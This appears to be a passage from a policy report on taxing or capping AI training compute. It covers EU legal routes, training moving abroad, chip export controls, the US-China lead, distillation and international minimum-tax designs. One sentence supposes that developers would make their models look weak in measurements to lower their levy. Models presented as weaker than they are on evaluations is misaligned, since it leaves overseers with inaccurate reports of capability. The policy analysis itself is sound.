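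The internal-market power has limits too. In 2000 the court annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because it did too little to remove barriers to trade between countries. Supporters of a cap on compute would have to show that national limits differed, or soon would, and that the differences hindered trade.

Another possibility is a fee that only covers the cost of supervision. The EU already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for this purpose, under a law it passed by majority vote. A fee of that size would pay for auditors without noticeably slowing training.

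A private agreement would be no safer legally in Europe than in the United States. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The competitors had held back a technology, although in this case the delay harmed the public.

### The routes compared

| Route | Votes needed | Speed | Flexibility | Legal risk |
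|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax through reconciliation | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber | Months, once both chambers want it | An agency can move rates within limits set by Congress | Low if the rate rises smoothly; the speech challenge is untested |
| US cap | 60 senators, a House majority and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber | Probably a year or more, including agency rules | An agency or a formula can adjust the limit | Low on the commerce power; the speech challenge is untested |
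| Agreement without an exemption | None | Weeks | Companies can change it whenever they all agree | Very high |
| Agreement with an exemption from Congress | The same as for a US cap | Weeks, once Congress has acted | Only within the terms of the exemption | Moderate; depends on the wording |
| EU tax | All 27 governments | Years, and possibly never | Large changes need all 27 again | Low once adopted |
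| EU cap | 15 governments with 65% of the population, and a majority in Parliament | About three years, if it went like the AI Act | The Commission can update technical details | Moderate; the legal basis is untested |

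## Keeping training from moving abroad

Economists call it leakage when a tax drives an activity to places or firms that the tax does not reach. Under a training levy, American companies could train their models abroad, or foreign rivals that do not owe the levy could gain ground while American developers slowed down. The government can do a good deal about the first problem, because it has power over American companies wherever they train. The extent of the second depends on how large the American lead is and how much foreign rivals rely on American work for their progress.

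### How easily training can move

A chatbot answers faster from nearby servers, and some countries require companies to store data locally, so part of the computing that serves customers has to stay near them. A training run has no customers waiting for it, so it can take place wherever there are enough chips and electricity.

Under the invented schedule used earlier, a developer that spends $24 billion a year on research compute owes $13 billion. If the levy counted only computing inside the United States, the developer could move $14 billion of that computing abroad and owe nothing, because the remaining $10 billion would fall within the exemption. Even if foreign computing cost 30 percent more, the move would add $4.2 billion to the developer's computing costs while saving it $13 billion in levy.

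Moving training abroad would take time, because companies would first have to build the data centres. Mint's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US firms building data centres abroad* puts India's capacity at about 1.6 gigawatts in August 2026 and says it could reach nearly 8 by 2030. According to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, Google plans to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland, and Meta and Anthropic have plans for Canada. A levy that covered only training in the United States might therefore drive little training abroad in its first year and much more by its fourth.

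### Taxing a company's training everywhere

The simplest remedy is to count all the research compute that a company and its affiliates use, in any country and on owned or rented chips. The developer in the example would then owe $13 billion wherever it trained. The United States already taxes its citizens on income from anywhere in the world. If a host country charged its own levy, the United States could subtract that payment from the developer's bill.

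American auditors need permission to inspect a data centre in another country, but the law can require the parent company to produce the logs. If some logs are missing, officials could assume heavy use, just as Sweden assumes high emissions when a plant fails to measure them.

A company might also try to avoid the levy by moving its legal home abroad. Since 2004, US tax law has treated such a company as still American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, unless it does substantial business in the new country. A levy could use a similar rule without the exception. But no such rule could stop researchers from resigning and founding a company in another country.

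### Charging for access to the home market

A tax on American companies can't reach a developer that has always been foreign, but that developer may want American customers. Suppose it spends $24 billion on research compute and makes 40 percent of its sales in the United States. The government could demand the full $13 billion as a condition of selling there. The developer would pay only if its American business was worth more than that, and otherwise it would leave the American market.

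The government could instead charge 40 percent of the levy, or $5.2 billion. The developer would be more likely to stay, but the marginal rate on its research would fall from 200 percent to 80 percent, and each additional American customer would slightly raise the developer's bill. The European Union's carbon border charge applies the same principle to imports such as steel and cement by charging for the emissions from making them abroad.

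Neither version affects a developer that sells nothing in the United States, and other governments might treat the charge as a tariff and retaliate.

### Using chip exports as leverage

American control over advanced chips lets the government influence foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for any data centre that supplies significant computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). A levy law could add the condition that a data centre receives chips only if it reports which developers rent them and refuses any that have not paid the levy.

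The condition would apply only to new chips, but these would soon provide most of the world's computing capacity. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips in use today will make up about 30 percent of the total in one year and 9 percent in two.

Existing controls have gaps, however. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Nvidia processors reached China despite the ban on selling them there, and that Chinese companies rent computing in other countries. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such rentals, but the Senate had not passed it by 22 November, according to *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

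Stricter controls also have a drawback. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that letting Chinese developers use chips in offshore data centres was a deliberate trade-off, because it drew their business away from China's own chip makers. If a levy's conditions made American chips unattractive, foreign buyers would have a reason to buy elsewhere, which would help build up a supplier that the United States does not control.

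### Trump's "tremendous tax"

At a news conference on 20 November, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no rate or starting date, did not say which companies would pay, and admitted that he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

The statement has no legal effect. IBTimes UK notes that Trump did not say which power he meant to use, and the tariff ruling described earlier makes it unlikely that he could act without Congress.

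A tax on overseas data centres would also work poorly as a training levy. It would apply to a Finnish data centre that only answers queries from European customers, yet it could miss a developer that trains on chips rented from a foreign owner. Mint points out that Trump's remarks concerned American companies, not Indian ones building in India. A worldwide levy on research compute would exempt the Finnish data centre and cover the rented chips.

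Companies have reasons to build abroad even without a levy. IBTimes UK reports that by 20 November voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures. If the government made it expensive to build abroad while towns refused to host data centres, American computing as a whole would grow more slowly, including the computing that serves customers.

### The American lead in computing

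The most optimistic argument about the second problem starts from the number of chips. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing capacity as China. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one. The Institute for Progress compares only the leading developers and puts the ratio at about 16 to one, even after counting the capacity Chinese developers rent abroad.

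Parrack also estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing of its Chinese counterpart, but that its research might go only 1.9 times as fast because extra computing brings diminishing returns. This is close to Gan's assumption that doubling the pace takes four times the computing. If both developers devote the same share of their chips to research, the American one could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29 percent of its present research compute.

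In the simple contest, a 200 percent levy cut research by 40 percent. A cut of that size would leave the American developer with 2.1 times its rival's research compute, and its research would still go almost one and a half times as fast as its rival's.

Parrack gives two further reasons to think pacing would sacrifice little. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not slow it much overall. A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal the models, so a slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could protect the lead. Both reasons are plausible, but a levy alone does not make anyone improve security.

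### How much Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models with similar scores. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives the recent example of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released on 23 October and scored 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April.

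The second figure relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The institute estimates that a 16-fold computing advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with computing in the past. It attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Evidence that distillation explains the gap is scarce, and comes partly from DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

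ChinaTalk's writer suspects that following the leading developers is worth more than this, because a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data for perhaps a tenth of the price and knows which methods have worked. The writer also adds about two months to the present lead, because American developers often keep their best models private for months before release. With both changes, the lead without following would be more than 15 months.

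If Chinese progress depends this heavily on American progress, a levy that slows American progress also slows Chinese progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the American lead is now 4 to 8 months, and that Chinese developers would need about a year to close it if American development stopped completely. They would then be moving at between a third and two thirds of today's American pace. Parrack's ratio of 1.9 also implies about half that pace.

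The table below shows how much of its lead the United States would lose in a year of slower research. The first cut is the 40 percent from the example above, and the second is the reduction that Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap would require. The table uses Gan's assumption about computing and the pace of research, and holds both countries' chip supplies constant.

| Chinese pace, compared with today's American pace | Lead lost in a year if research compute falls by 40% | Lead lost in a year if it falls by a factor of 4.4 |
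|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 0.3 months |
| Two thirds | None | 2.3 months |
| The same | 2.7 months | 6.3 months |

The bottom row shows the common fear that China would carry on at full speed whatever American companies did, in which case the larger cut would use up the whole lead in about a year. The top row may be too favourable because, unlike after a complete stop, American developers would still be producing work for Chinese developers to copy. A moderate levy therefore looks tolerable on most assumptions, but a severe one is tolerable only if Chinese developers depend on American work.

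None of these analyses models a tax. Parrack has in mind something like a cap on research compute, and ChinaTalk considers delayed releases and limits on computing or on the use of AI in research. Lifland and colleagues list taxes among possible incentives but calculate only the effects of their allocation and automation rules. A developer under a cap keeps its money and earns more from customers, whereas one that pays a $13 billion levy has that much less to spend on chips. A levy could therefore gradually reduce the computing advantage these arguments depend on.

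### Ways the lead could prove smaller

The case that America has a comfortable lead weakens quickly if export controls fail. If smuggling and foreign rentals doubled the leading Chinese developer's computing power, the American developer's advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to 1.75-fold, and a 40 percent cut in the American developer's research would then leave the two almost level. American policy can also narrow the lead. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* recounts that in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, which was designed to comply with earlier controls.

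China could also pool its computing. If its leading developer now has a third of the country's total, giving it the rest would cut the American advantage to less than 1.2-fold. American companies would struggle to do the same because antitrust law restricts how far they can combine. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that such concentration would be difficult because Chinese companies compete so vigorously with one another. Complete pooling would also leave no chips to serve Chinese customers.

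The United States' lead over China may be smaller in the skills that matter most, because an average over many tests can hide differences between skills. ChinaTalk finds China closest in programming by AI agents, the skill most useful for building better AI. Distillers have concentrated on this skill. Anthropic reported that one campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

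Even an accurate measurement of a country's lead would not settle how much of it the country should be willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of China makes Americans overrate Chinese progress, and that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down. A government could also overestimate its lead, and might notice only after losing it.

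A levy law could reduce both dangers by setting a threshold in advance. For example, rates could fall automatically if the measured lead dropped below four months. Officials would have to measure unreleased American models as well as public ones, and developers who wanted a tax cut would have a reason to make their models look weak.

### What an international levy would need

Lifland and colleagues think the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an agreement that included China could gain several years or even decades. Such an agreement would have to deal with unmonitored computing and with an overhang that would grow for as long as the agreement lasted.

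Governments sharing a levy would need a common way to count research compute and a threshold that applied to each company's worldwide total. If every country had its own $10 billion exemption, a developer could spread $30 billion of research over three countries and owe nothing. Agreeing on definitions would be slow. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for a Europe-wide AI tax in 2024 but admitted he was unsure how to design one.

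Countries could charge different rates, as they do under the global minimum tax on company profits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, arranged that tax to stop companies from moving profits to places with very low taxes. It sets a floor of 15 percent for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country collects $50 million, and the parent company's government collects another $100 million as a top-up. If the parent's government does not take part, other countries where the group operates can collect the top-up instead.

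A training levy could copy this. Suppose member countries agree on a minimum rate of 50 percent and a developer does $5 billion of taxable research in another country.

| Host country's rate | Host collects | Developer's home country adds | Total levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion |

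A low rate benefits neither the developer nor the host, because another government would collect the difference. The host therefore has good reason to charge the full 50 percent itself. It could still attract developers by collecting the levy and returning it as free electricity or a building grant, so the agreement would have to subtract such subsidies from the tax that a developer had paid.

### How far the minimum tax has held

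More than 140 countries committed to the OECD's plan, but Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that the United States withdrew its support in January 2025, and that a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from the minimum. Those are the companies that matter most here. A companion plan to let countries tax part of a company's profits based on where its customers are has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

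The top-up under the global minimum tax was designed to work even if some governments refused to join, but the United States threatened its partners and got its companies excused. Without American support, an international training levy would probably end up excusing American companies too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American support would let the levy cover most frontier research from the start, because the United States could tax its own companies' training everywhere without waiting for other countries.

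China would be the main gap in an international training levy. It committed to the OECD plan, but that plan required only a share of company profits. A levy would require China to slow its own developers while they were behind and to let outsiders check its computing. The payments to other countries discussed earlier might persuade smaller hosts to cooperate but would do little to persuade China.

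#### A higher minimum for AI companies

The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, wants to adapt the OECD system to a world in which AI companies earn much of the income that now goes to workers. It proposes gradually raising the global minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 percent, while each country would still set its own rates for everyone else.

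It would also give customers' countries more to tax. Suppose a company has $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit. The stalled plan treats profit above 10 percent of revenue as residual, in this case $20 billion, and shares out a quarter of it, or $5 billion. A country that provides a tenth of the revenue could tax $500 million. The Windfall Trust would raise the shared portion to as much as half, which could double that amount.

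Like any profits tax, this tax would do little to slow training, but it would offer a way to collect money from companies that operate worldwide and divide it among countries. The Windfall Trust concedes that governments are unlikely to adopt it soon and describes it as a long-term strategy.

### Models that anyone can download

Most Chinese companies release their best models free for anyone to download, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. This weakens a charge for access to the American market, because the developer does not need to sell anything there. The government could tax an American cloud company that runs such a model for paying customers, but it could not realistically tax everyone who runs a copy on their own machines.

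A free model also lets others skip the taxed stage, because the expensive pre-training is already done. A small company could download one and spend a few million dollars on further training, far below any threshold meant for frontier developers. A threshold low enough to cover that company would also cover thousands of universities and ordinary businesses.

A government also cannot recall a model after its release. If free models trail the best American ones by about six months, any ability that a levy failed to delay at the frontier would soon be available to people who never paid the levy. A levy can still delay new abilities, and if Chinese developers depend on American work, it would delay their free versions too. Once people have downloaded a model, governments would have to rely on other protections, such as fixing the software flaws it could help attackers exploit.
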